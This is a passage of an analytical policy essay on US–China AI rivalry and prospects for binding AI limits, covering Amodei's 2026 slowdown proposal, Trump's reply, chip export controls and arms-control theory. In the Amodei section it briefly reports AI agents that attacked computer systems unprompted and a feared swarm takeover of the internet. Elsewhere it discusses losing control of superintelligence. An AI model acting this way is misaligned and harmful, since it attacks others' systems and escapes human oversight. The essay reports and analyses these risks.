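By 2026 cabinet members routinely described AI as a race. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race?*, a podcast episode, opens with clips of Bessent and Burgum. Bessent called the United States an AI superpower, said that China was "trailing substantially" and wanted to make sure the lead lasted. The remarks are good evidence of what the two men believed, or wanted the public to believe, but they are not evidence that either had changed his mind about a particular agreement because of China.

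### What Amodei proposed in September 2026

The closest thing to a direct test came when the heads of several American AI companies said they wanted to slow down. Their employees had been pressing for this. In July 2026, more than 1,300 people at frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, a Washington think tank. On 8 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction, according to Mok's *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (2026).

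Four days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). In January he had argued that slowing down was impossible because autocracies would carry on, as Puel notes in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)* (2026). He changed his mind partly because AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The other reason was an incident involving OpenAI and the software platform Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems without being asked to. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet.

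He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes coordination difficult.
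3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible", while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

Amodei did not ask anyone to stop training models, and he said there should be a limit to how much democracies slow down on their own. *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) quotes him as saying that the slowdown should be "limited by the lead" that American companies hold over authoritarian regimes, chiefly the Chinese Communist Party. A greater slowdown, he argued, would let projects associated with the party pull ahead. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes him explaining the danger: those projects would take the risks that American companies were avoiding and, if they got away with it, could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

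Amodei wanted Washington to preserve the lead by keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China. He also wanted it to act against smuggling and Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad. But he accepted that a worldwide slowdown would need China's cooperation, as Castillo and Chan report in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

Dario Amodei thought that even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies spent the time on alignment. But David Sacks, while he was Trump's AI adviser, guessed that China was perhaps three to six months behind, in a remark quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations. If Sacks was right, American companies could delay the frontier by half a year at most before using up their lead, which was the limit Amodei himself set. The rest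 of the time would have to come from a longer lead or an agreement with Beijing. Cutting China off from chips might lengthen the lead, but it would also make Beijing less willing to agree.

The estimate is rough, and Bessent evidently thought the gap was larger. But even with a full year's lead, democracies acting alone could deliver only the low end of what Amodei hoped for.

The race argument shaped this proposal, because without China Amodei would have had no reason to tie the slowdown to the size of a lead. By early December he supported an outright pause only if it included a verifiable global freeze with China, as Betz reports in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (2026). He made restraint depend more on Beijing as he considered stronger forms of it, as the security-dilemma account predicts.

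His change of mind also counts against the stronger claim that rivalry makes restraint impossible. The rivalry had not eased between January and September, but his fear of a disaster had grown. In several of the formal models of the race, a greater fear of disaster is enough to make restraint worthwhile. However, he was only one executive and could not commit a government.

According to Shultz, Amodei also told CBS News that the two countries could probably sign a treaty banning the use of AI to produce biological weapons. Neither country would give up much under such a ban. His pessimism about China therefore applied mainly to limits on AI capability.

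### Trump's reply

Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI said the same day that they agreed with Amodei. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed the call, and Microsoft's Satya Nadella indicated that he agreed. Altman said he would delay OpenAI's stock-market listing until at least 2027 because of safety concerns, according to NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). Jensen Huang, whose company, Nvidia, designs the leading AI chips, dismissed the risks as overblown.

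Trump answered on 13 September, telling reporters in Ireland that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). Taken literally, this describes a winner-take-all contest, and a prize that large can turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma.

But within a couple of days Trump had given several other reasons. He said the critics were talking about things that would not happen, and he called the alarm "a hoax". He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them into bankruptcy. He wrote that the only safeguard the country needed was a strong and intelligent president. If he thought the danger was imaginary, he had no reason to slow down, whatever China did.

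Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, made the race argument more directly. He opposed a moratorium, arguing that China would overtake the United States, and said that if Congress rushed into regulation, "we will lose the race to China". He still wanted some guardrails and called for a meeting with the companies. His argument may well have made a law less likely that month, but legislation was already unlikely. Superville and Tang point out that even narrow attempts to regulate the technology industry had failed in Congress for years.

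Sacks, by then co-chair of a White House advisory council, told the companies that he would support a decision to slow down if their unreleased models were frightening enough, and that they should stop pretending they needed anyone's permission. This position is difficult to reconcile with a fear of losing to China. A slowdown that companies choose gives up as much of the lead as one that the law requires, so a person whose main worry was China should have opposed both. Sacks objected to regulation, which he suspected Amodei of wanting in order to hold back newer rivals. He may have made the offer expecting the executives not to slow down, in which case it is weak evidence of what he would have accepted.

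He was also too quick to say they needed no permission. Leicht and Singer (2026) note in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that the president might be able to use competition law to stop companies from coordinating a slowdown. They add that companies had yet to agree on what a properly paced research programme would be, and that the science of verifying one was still young. These obstacles would exist even without a Chinese competitor.

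The administration had also shown in June that it would restrain a leading American company when it saw a specific danger. It banned Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models for a couple of weeks, fearing that users could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. It used export-control law because the United States had no specific AI safety law. A short ban on access to two models is a much milder step than a slowdown in research, but anyone who believed that every week counted against China would have hesitated to impose it.

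On 29 September Trump and the executives signed an accord at the White House. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists Amodei, Musk, Huang, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman among the signatories. Each company promised to set up internal controls, hire an independent auditor to test them, and have a board committee review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable (Hürriyet Daily News, *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge*). The accord's text leaves open turning the steps into law later.

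The accord resembles a weaker version of Amodei's first step. It does not limit the pace of development or include a plan for coordinating with China. Someone who believes in the race would expect this, because an audit slows development much less than a limit on its pace would, but so would someone who thinks Trump simply dislikes regulation. The outcome therefore does not show which explanation is right.

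The episode also did not test whether Trump would refuse a *mutual* slowdown. Amodei's call asked companies in democracies to slow down first, and "whoever wins AI wins" is a natural reply to that request. Coxon had urged Washington and Beijing to slow down together, and IFP recommended that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification methods. A Chinese offer to accept the same limits, under inspection, would have been a clearer test.

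### Whether Beijing offered to restrain itself

No such offer came in reply to Amodei's essay. Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for the Chinese foreign ministry, said on 14 September that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. He called for open and inclusive AI development, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). China's commerce ministry called the essay further proof of an American pursuit of "technological hegemony", according to Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026).

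It is unclear what Beijing was rejecting. Xinhua, the state news agency, presented Guo's remarks as a response to calls for slower development and did not mention the chip restrictions, while Castillo and Chan of the Associated Press presented them as a response to an essay that called for curbs on China. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator whom Stan quotes, complained that Amodei admitted pacing AI would need China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Because Amodei had called for a slowdown and restrictions together, the official replies give little indication of how China would treat a slowdown without new restrictions.

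Singer thinks the reply reflected the geopolitics of the moment and that Beijing's position may change if Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. This view has some support, since the head of China's Ministry of State Security had recently called in an article for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. Concern about safety at home does not mean Beijing would accept foreign limits, but without it Beijing would have little reason to consider them.

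China had put forward its own plans for international governance before September. On 26 July 2025, three days after the White House published its Action Plan, Premier Li Qiang presented a Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably to be based there. Li warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. The Chinese plan gives the United Nations a central role and covers shared infrastructure, open-source models, technical standards, risk assessment and help for developing countries. President Xi Jinping promoted the proposed organisation again at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders later that year. He has also urged the Global South to build a common framework and presented China as a pioneer of open-source AI.

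These proposals would give China influence over the rules and win it partners without requiring it to limit its own AI development. Neither the Action Plan nor the proposal for the new organisation offers to cap the capability of China's own models, stop research into self-improving systems or admit foreign inspectors. China regulates its AI companies at home, but it can relax those rules whenever it likes without having to explain why to any other government. Beijing's enthusiasm for global governance is therefore weak evidence that it would have signed an agreement on the red lines Washington refused to discuss.

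One explanation for this caution is a fear that limits agreed while the United States is ahead would make its lead permanent. Tong Zhao, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, has described this fear among Chinese strategists. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) likewise assumes that China will not accept a deal on the pace of AI that always leaves it second.

Some Americans draw the opposite conclusion from China's position. NIPP (2026), a defence-policy think tank, argued in a July paper that China wants AI arms control *because* it is behind. On this view, Beijing intends to cheat, knowing that American courts would hold American companies to the treaty while the Communist Party would prevent its enforcement in China. The paper compares this with German evasion of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet conduct under nuclear agreements.

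Both fears make sense, but they apply to different agreements. Suppose the United States is six months ahead. If both countries freeze their models now, the gap stays at six months and the Chinese strategists are right to worry. If both agree to stop at the current American level, China can keep working until it catches up, and the United States loses its lead even if nobody cheats. An agreement that satisfied one side about its rank would tend to alarm the other. Better inspection would not remove this problem of relative gains. The problem would matter much less for a ban on AI-controlled nuclear launches, which would not affect who has the better model.

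The NIPP paper's claim about cheating is more speculative. Such intentions are hard to document, and a country that wanted to slow an expensive race would probably also prefer arms control. The paper is still useful as evidence of what some influential Americans believe about China. A government that accepted its argument would treat any Chinese offer as a trick.

### How chip controls and distillation deepened the distrust

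In October 2022 the Biden administration imposed sweeping controls on exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, American policymakers had at first worried about misuse of advanced AI in general. They then focused on the risk that China, as an authoritarian state, might misuse AI or gain strategic advantages by reaching artificial general intelligence first, and slowing China down became a goal in itself.

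The chip export controls are the clearest case of the race argument changing policy. They cost American chip companies sales in a huge market, and they would have had no purpose without a rival. Administrations of both parties kept them, although Trump later allowed some advanced chips to be sold to China. The controls also began almost three years before the Global Call, so campaigners were asking the two governments to cooperate on a technology that the United States was already trying to keep from China.

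To Chinese observers, the US restrictions kept growing. A scholar writing for Fudan University describes how Washington went from controlling particular products to controlling the whole process by which China builds frontier AI, including chip design, manufacturing, memory and model training. The Biden administration had called its approach a "small yard" with a high fence, meaning strict controls on a few critical technologies. In the scholar's view, the controls spread beyond those few technologies, and Trump's second administration went further by contesting control of the global AI ecosystem. According to an analysis from Tsinghua University, the competition has many characteristics of a security dilemma, including mutual suspicion and uncertainty about intentions.

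The American case for the controls is also partly defensive. In a policy paper on how the competition might stand in 2028, Anthropic says the controls have helped preserve the democracies' advantage in computing power, and argues that democracies must lead so that they can shape the rules for AI. That argument gives Chinese officials a reason to doubt an Anthropic proposal for a slowdown. Xiao Qian, a governance scholar at Tsinghua, added a commercial reason, which is that the company competes with China's open-source models.

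Americans had their own grounds for suspicion in distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely distill their own models, but Anthropic accused several Chinese companies, including Moonshot, of illicitly extracting capabilities from its closed models. According to *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models* (2026), the Trump administration came to regard such large-scale efforts as "adversarial" and threatened sanctions. Amodei's September essay also called for a crackdown.

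If the accusations are accurate, some Chinese companies are willing to break a rival's terms of service for commercial advantage. That is poor evidence that the Chinese government would break a treaty, because companies in many countries ignore such terms and a treaty would create different obligations and penalties. The accusations probably still made American officials less trusting.

Distillation also weakens the case for racing. If Chinese companies can copy much of what American models learn, each American advance soon helps them too. Speed then does less to preserve the American lead, so the United States would lose less by slowing down. Amodei responded by proposing to stop the copying, and Washington's interest in sanctions was consistent with that approach.

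The controls could in principle help produce an agreement. Goldstein and Salib want the United States to be ready to threaten "throttling" to bargain for a mutual deal on the pace of AI. The threat can work only if Beijing believes that the pressure will end when it complies. Bessent's stated aim of keeping the lead has no end point, and neither does Amodei's advice to hold back chips to preserve that lead. If China expects the restrictions to continue whatever it signs, it has no prospect of relief from them by accepting a prohibition.

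## The view that the race is a political argument more than a fact

Some researchers accept that the United States and China compete over AI but reject officials' claim that both governments are racing towards superintelligence because the winner will dominate the world. They regard that claim as largely an American invention. If they are right, Washington has been refusing limits partly for fear of losing a race that Beijing is not in, and correcting this mistake might do more to bring about a treaty than better inspection would.

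### From a warning about rhetoric to "The Most Dangerous Fiction"

Two Cambridge researchers, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), gave a mild early version of this view in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*. They treated race rhetoric and an actual race as separate dangers, either of which might lead developers to cut corners on safety or make conflict more likely. They thought the rhetoric had some basis, since companies were competing for a small pool of talented people and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI. But they looked for other ways of describing AI development that might encourage collaboration.

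By 2025 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's position had hardened. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* he wrote that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung quote this passage in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) and broadly agree with him. They suspect that some promoters of the story believe it while others may be inflating the threat on purpose, and they note that groups with inside knowledge and a stake in competitive policies have exaggerated foreign threats before.

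In The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke called competition between the US and China inevitable for now, but they deny that China is racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can at least match humans at most cognitive tasks. In their view, the race to AGI is between American companies, which cite the danger of a Chinese AGI to justify it.

Other writers also accept that the rivalry is real but object to describing it as a race. Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that the idea of a decisive AGI race rests on an incomplete understanding of China. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, by He and Heeks, traces the talk of a new cold war largely to "securitisation", the habit of treating a technology as a matter of national security.

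### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

Much of the evidence for this view comes from Chinese planning documents, mainly the AI Plus initiative, a national programme for spreading AI through the economy, which economists call diffusion. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the initiative does not mention AGI or superintelligence. Its most urgent aims are economic growth and coping with demographic change. China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, whose benefits came from wide use rather than from having them first.

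An analysis published by the British International Studies Association also finds that American and Chinese official documents differ in tone. The American documents are about winning the race, or at least not losing it. The Chinese ones describe a competitive world too, but they present AI mainly as an opportunity for national development and put less emphasis on military uses.

Spending also supports this view. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have announced $650 billion in AI spending for a single year. By contrast, Zhipu AI, one of the best-known Chinese developers, had raised about $2 billion in total, according to Transformer, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. The Chinese government had also made no concerted move to pool the country's computing power, which a state project to build AGI would require.

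The evidence varies in strength. Public documents are a fair guide to what officials want their own bureaucracy to do, but a secret programme would not appear in them. The spending gap is weaker evidence, because American export controls limit what Chinese companies can buy, so they would spend less on advanced chips even if they were desperate to catch up. The absence of pooled computing power is stronger evidence, because Beijing could order pooling without anyone's permission, and a shortage of chips would make it more useful.

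The Jamestown Foundation, an American research group, argues the opposite in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*. It says the Chinese state builds computing centres, funds research and sets standards, and expects companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance to apply breakthroughs at scale. Beijing therefore does not have to choose between diffusion and AGI. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, has called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal.

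Wu does not speak for the Communist Party, though, and the party has not obviously taken his advice. In ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a debate about China's intentions, one side recalls a meeting between Premier Li Qiang and Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI company DeepSeek, supposedly about the government's 2025 work report. The report repeated the AI Plus initiative and mentioned AI-enabled phones and computers, but it did not announce the national push towards AGI that Liang may have hoped for.

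By 2026 the evidence had shifted somewhat towards Jamestown's view. In its new Five-Year Plan, released in March, China promised to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The wording was cautious, but AGI now appeared in the country's main planning document. Chinese models were also only a few months behind American ones, perhaps three to six by David Sacks's estimate, which would be unlikely if China had no interest in the frontier.

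The small gap between Chinese and American models shows that China could quickly join a race to superintelligence, but not that it has done so. Chinese companies may be keeping up because they compete with one another for customers and because distillation lets them copy some of what American models can do. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* reports that, on current assessments, China was "not close" to automating AI research, the step that many people in Washington and San Francisco consider decisive.

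Beijing seems to want strong general models as part of modernising its economy, and it has not put superintelligence ahead of its other goals. It is therefore a serious competitor, but not the opponent that many Americans describe. The claim that China is not racing was reasonable in 2025 but needs more qualification now.

China had not proposed a ban on developing superintelligence by December 2026, which is a problem for the view that Beijing has little interest in the technology. If that view were right, China would give up very little under a ban and might be expected to propose one, if only to embarrass Washington. It may have held back partly because it fears foreign inspectors or believes AGI is too far off to be worth bargaining over. But the lack of an offer suggests that Beijing at least wants to keep the option of developing superintelligence.

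### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman challenge the case for racing by examining what follows from its American advocates' own premises, rather than whether China is racing. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The case for such a plan assumes that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments know what is at stake and put their own survival first.

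Superintelligence would give a state a decisive advantage only if it increased military power so suddenly that rivals could not keep up. It would also have to undermine nuclear deterrence, because a state that can still retaliate is not at anyone's mercy. Both conditions make racing more dangerous. A government that expects to lose its deterrent has a strong reason to attack the rival project before it succeeds, perhaps with cyberattacks or limited strikes on data centres and chip factories.

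That government might hold off if it did not understand the stakes, but people who argue for racing assume that governments do understand them. It might also hold off if it did not know about the project, but Katzke and Futerman think so large a project would be almost impossible to hide. If it held off because it thought it could still win, the race would be close and the United States might lose.

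If the United States won the race without a war, it could still lose control of a system it had built in a hurry. Even if Americans kept control, the few people in charge of the system would have overwhelming power over everyone else in the country, which could end the liberal democracy that the race was meant to protect from China.

Katzke and Futerman illustrate the resulting assurance game with a table of payoffs. Each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The printed table appears to swap these last two numbers, but only this version fits the argument.) With these payoffs, each state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will too.

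In another, much less encouraging example from the same paper, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese dominance. A government that thinks those two outcomes equally bad, and cares only about survival, will go ahead. Holding back would be safer only if the government were more than 90% confident that China would not build one.

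The results differ so much because the example leaves out the danger of war, while in the table even the winner gains almost nothing from racing. If there were also a 15% chance (an invented figure) that the American project would provoke a ruinous war, the total risk of going ahead would be 23.5%, and holding back would be safer. The argument for an agreement therefore depends on probabilities that no government can estimate well.

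Even if the numbers favour restraint, the two governments may not agree to it. They would first have to accept the argument's premises, and their leaders mostly do not. Trump said in September that whoever wins AI wins, but he also called the alarm about it a hoax. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, has dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as a distraction, according to Transformer. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke found that most of China's influential policy advisers were also unconvinced that AGI was near. The trap applies only to people who think superintelligence is decisive, dangerous and close enough to worry about now.

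Many officials and investors probably expect AI to bring large but gradual advantages. Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* does not show that they should stop racing. *China won't win the AI race*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, suggests that gradual economic, military and industrial gains look like "even more reason to race". Katzke and Futerman think rivals could roughly keep pace if progress were gradual. That would remove the fear of sudden conquest, but also much of the reason for either side to give up a valuable technology.

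Even governments that held the right beliefs would need a way to check compliance. Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic about verification than Coe and Vaynman are about arms control in general. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to look different from civilian AI and to need enormous data centres, which satellites can see. Countries could also keep military computing at other sites, so inspectors would learn fewer secrets.

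In late 2026, it looks doubtful that governments could check whether a rival is building superintelligence. American companies develop their most advanced models as commercial products, so it is hard to tell a civilian project from a superintelligence project. Katzke and Futerman concede that checking would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or needed much less computing power. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to eventually make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware.

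Katzke and Futerman consider political will a greater barrier than technology. They are probably right, at least for the first steps. But their argument shows what governments would want if they held certain beliefs, and it offers little help in persuading governments to hold them.

### China as an argument against domestic rules

If race framing is mainly a justification, we would expect companies to use it to support whatever they already want, and they largely have. In 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate after the scandal over Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data, he warned that restricting American innovation in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. The AI Now Institute, an American research group, reported that by 2023 technology companies and their allies in national security were citing the race to oppose antitrust enforcement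 and data-privacy rules and to argue for government support for AI.

In 2024, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website to tell Californians that SB 1047, a state bill, would "let China take the lead on AI". The bill would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before release. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The China argument may have contributed, but his main stated objection was that the bill singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them.

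The next year, supporters of a federal moratorium on state AI laws ran advertisements saying that "we can't let China get the upper hand", as Lawfare reports. The American Edge Project, a Meta-funded group, argued that a patchwork of state laws would help China surge ahead. The Senate still removed the moratorium from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1, so race framing was not enough to get an unpopular policy passed.

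People have used the same premise to support very different demands, some of them incompatible:

| Who cited the race with China | What they wanted |
|---|---|
| The Biden administration | To deny China advanced chips |
| Anthropic | Tighter controls on chips |
| Nvidia, and David Sacks as Trump's AI adviser | To sell American chips and software as widely as possible |
| OpenAI, in its advice on Trump's AI Action Plan | More data centres, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules |
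| The American Edge Project | No patchwork of state AI laws |

OpenAI's document mentions China more than 30 times and cites it in support of every proposal, according to Transformer. Copyright is the most revealing case, since a company that trains models on other people's writing would want looser copyright rules even without competition from China. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, calls it an open secret in Washington that you can "attach the word China to anything" and get it done.

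The timing of Trump's decision to revoke Biden's AI order also gives this view some support. He revoked it on his first day in office, the same day that DeepSeek released R1, a Chinese model that startled American investors. David Sacks then said R1 showed that Trump had been right. Even if it did, R1 could hardly have been the reason for the decision, since it came out that same day.

Transformer is not a neutral source. Its main funder, Coefficient Giving, supports work on catastrophic risks and so has some sympathy for regulation. The article acknowledges this, and also that the same foundation funded two of the research organisations that helped to shape Biden's approach to China. This complicates the claim that the race story is just industry lobbying. Some of the officials behind the chip controls came from circles worried about existential risk, had little to gain commercially, and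 seem to have believed that reaching AGI first would be decisive.

Race framing was probably a cause for some people and a justification for others. The historian Niall Ferguson thinks it was mostly a cause. According to The Irish Times' *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* (2026), he argues that rivalry with China largely explains why Washington has not regulated the race among American companies, and that the race can't be controlled without a US–China agreement. The second claim is too strong if it means that no domestic regulation can come first. California passed a weaker safety law in 2025, the year after the veto, without any such agreement.

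Lobbyists have also used the argument to oppose any talks with China. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists at an event in Washington in 2026 and called for cooperation on AI rules, the head of the American Edge Project accused US lawmakers like him of walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting another country set the global standard. A prohibition that needs both governments' consent is hard to promote if discussing it with Chinese experts looks disloyal.

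It is unclear how far any of this changes public opinion. In a seven-country survey in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), support for regulating AI was highest in China, Britain and the United States. People who saw AI as risky were more supportive, and political ideology made no significant difference. The American result suggests that politicians who cite China against regulation are not simply following their voters. (Support in China is harder to interpret, because regulating AI is already government policy there.)

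The survey's experiment tested which features of regulation people prefer, not how race framing affects their support for it. Researchers could measure that effect by telling a random half of respondents that new rules would let China win, then comparing their answers with the other half's. If support were nearly the same in both groups, race framing would matter mainly through its effect on officials.

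### Selling H200 chips to a rival

A government in an all-out race would not let its opponent buy the equipment needed to win, but the Trump administration did so more than once. In 2025 it let Nvidia resume sales to China of the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. The decision angered many national-security specialists in Washington. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) contrasts it with the administration's AI plan, whose cover promised "Winning the Race".

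The H200 is a more important case because companies use it both to train and to run advanced models. After meeting Xi Jinping in 2025, Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy it. In January 2026, his administration began considering export applications individually, subject to security conditions. According to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, this followed months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive. The chips passed through the United States so the government could collect a 25% tariff.

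The head of the US bureau in charge of export controls pressed his staff to approve sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

Huang defended chip sales to China by saying that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", as Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports. David Sacks argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a greater incentive to make its own. He defined winning the race as having the world run on American technology. By that definition, selling chips to China is a way to win, provided that China stays dependent on them.

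The reasoning is coherent, but it applies to a contest for market share. If superintelligence were a few years away and would give its first owner control of the world, customer loyalty would matter very little. Rendall and colleagues treat the loosening of the controls as a sign that the American government has not consistently adopted a racing posture. That seems right, although the H200 was no longer Nvidia's newest design, and a government that wants to stay ahead could still allow sales of an older chip.

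China's behaviour fit the race story just as poorly. More Chinese buyers had American licences for Nvidia H200 chips in July 2026, but Li (2026) found in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that deliveries were negligible. Beijing was licensing imports case by case. When it approved the first deliveries in August, to ByteDance and Tencent, most of each company's allowance had to stay outside mainland China, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

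Beijing accepted slower AI progress to protect its own chip industry, whereas a government racing to superintelligence would presumably want every good chip it could get. The decision is hard to reconcile with a belief that the next two or three years will decide everything, though it could be preparation for a longer race, since a country that makes its own chips is safe from American controls.

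Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation to China in the quarter ending 25 October. In November its acting chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping them but gave no reason. The announcement came a day after new American export rules and a week after Huang's resignation, so it could reflect a harder line in Washington, the loss of the policy's main advocate, or both.

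### When a belief creates the race

The idea of a race can do harm even if the race is a fiction. If American officials believe in it, they will restrict chips and refuse to negotiate, and Chinese officials will have to respond to that behaviour whatever they think of AGI. Rendall and colleagues accept that China may feel compelled to race if the story takes hold. In an assurance game, rhetoric can start a race by slightly lowering each side's confidence that the other will hold back. How large a drop is needed depends on the payoffs. With the payoffs in Katzke and Futerman's table, restraint requires only 11% confidence, but the costly ban in the security-dilemma example, where mutual restraint was worth 4 and racing alone 3, required 67%. In that example, a fall from 70% to 60% would be enough to start a race that neither side wanted.

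When the White House published its Action Plan in July 2025, Chinese experts were gathering in Shanghai for the World AI Conference. Transformer reported that one participant said the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. A single remark is weak evidence, but the effect is plausible because a Chinese official who proposes limits has to explain why China should slow down while its rival promises to win.

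A race that begins this way would not end just because Americans stopped talking about it. China would still have its new chip factories, and its officials would remember why they built them. Someone who was right to deny the race in 2025 could therefore be wrong by 2028.

China would look more like it had started racing if Beijing concentrated computing power in one project, stopped Chinese companies from releasing their best models openly, or dropped its limits on foreign chips. If it did all three, the sceptics would have a very weak case. If it kept favouring domestic chips and spreading AI through industry even as AI research became more automated, the American claim that China is racing would look much weaker.

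Whether race framing drives American policy is a separate matter, and the best evidence would come from cases where people's beliefs conflict with their interests. Nvidia's view of China suits a company that sells chips, and OpenAI's suits one that wants data centres and training data, so both are weak evidence of what their leaders believe. It would be more informative if a company supported a safety law after learning that China had adopted a similar one, or if officials dropped their objections to a ban once they had good evidence that China was complying with it.

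## The view that rivals can bind themselves where their interests overlap

Washington and Beijing could be competing seriously over AI and still agree on some prohibitions. Enemies often fear some of the same things, such as a war that neither intended, and each may gain by accepting limits in return for the other's. On this view, rivalry limits which agreements are possible without ruling all of them out. If so, hostility alone cannot explain why no AI red line was binding by December 2026.

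### Arms control as something enemies do

The economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin gave this view its classic form in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). They treated arms control as cooperation between potential enemies who share an interest in avoiding an unwanted war. In a 1960 essay, later reprinted, Schelling (2005) had already urged strategists to look beyond disarmament to any military collaboration that would make war less likely or less violent. *The Future of Arms Control* (1961) adds the aim of reducing the costs and risks of preparing for war, and notes that arms control measures need not reduce the level of armament.

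The argument depends on the difference between a zero-sum contest, in which one side's gain is always the other's loss, and a contest that both can lose. In a preface to *The strategy of conflict*, Schelling recalls a former British defence minister who knew that conflict and common interest could coexist but had assumed they were separable. The book showed him they could be parts of the same conflict. AI fits this description well, because the same model can give a country a military advantage and endanger everyone, including that country.

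Governments can comply with agreements of this kind without trusting each other. Each expects to be worse off if it cheats, usually because the other side would notice and respond. Some measures are worth taking even without the threat of a response. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) gives the example of permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. In the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for them with the Soviet Union. Americans were safer if a rogue Soviet officer could not fire a warhead, whatever else Moscow did.

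In the worked example of the security dilemma, a government needed confidence of at least *a*/(*a* + *b*) that its rival would comply with a ban before complying itself, where *a* was its loss from holding back while its rival raced. If a measure makes a government safer even when its rival does nothing, *a* is zero or less and the government needs no confidence in its rival. Few AI red lines meet this condition. Keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions comes close, because it lowers a government's own risk of starting a war by accident.

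### Two conditions for a verifiable agreement

For most other bans, governments would want to check compliance without giving away too much. The "dead zone" in which Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI comes from their study of when this is possible. Vaynman and Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), argue that two features of a technology matter most:

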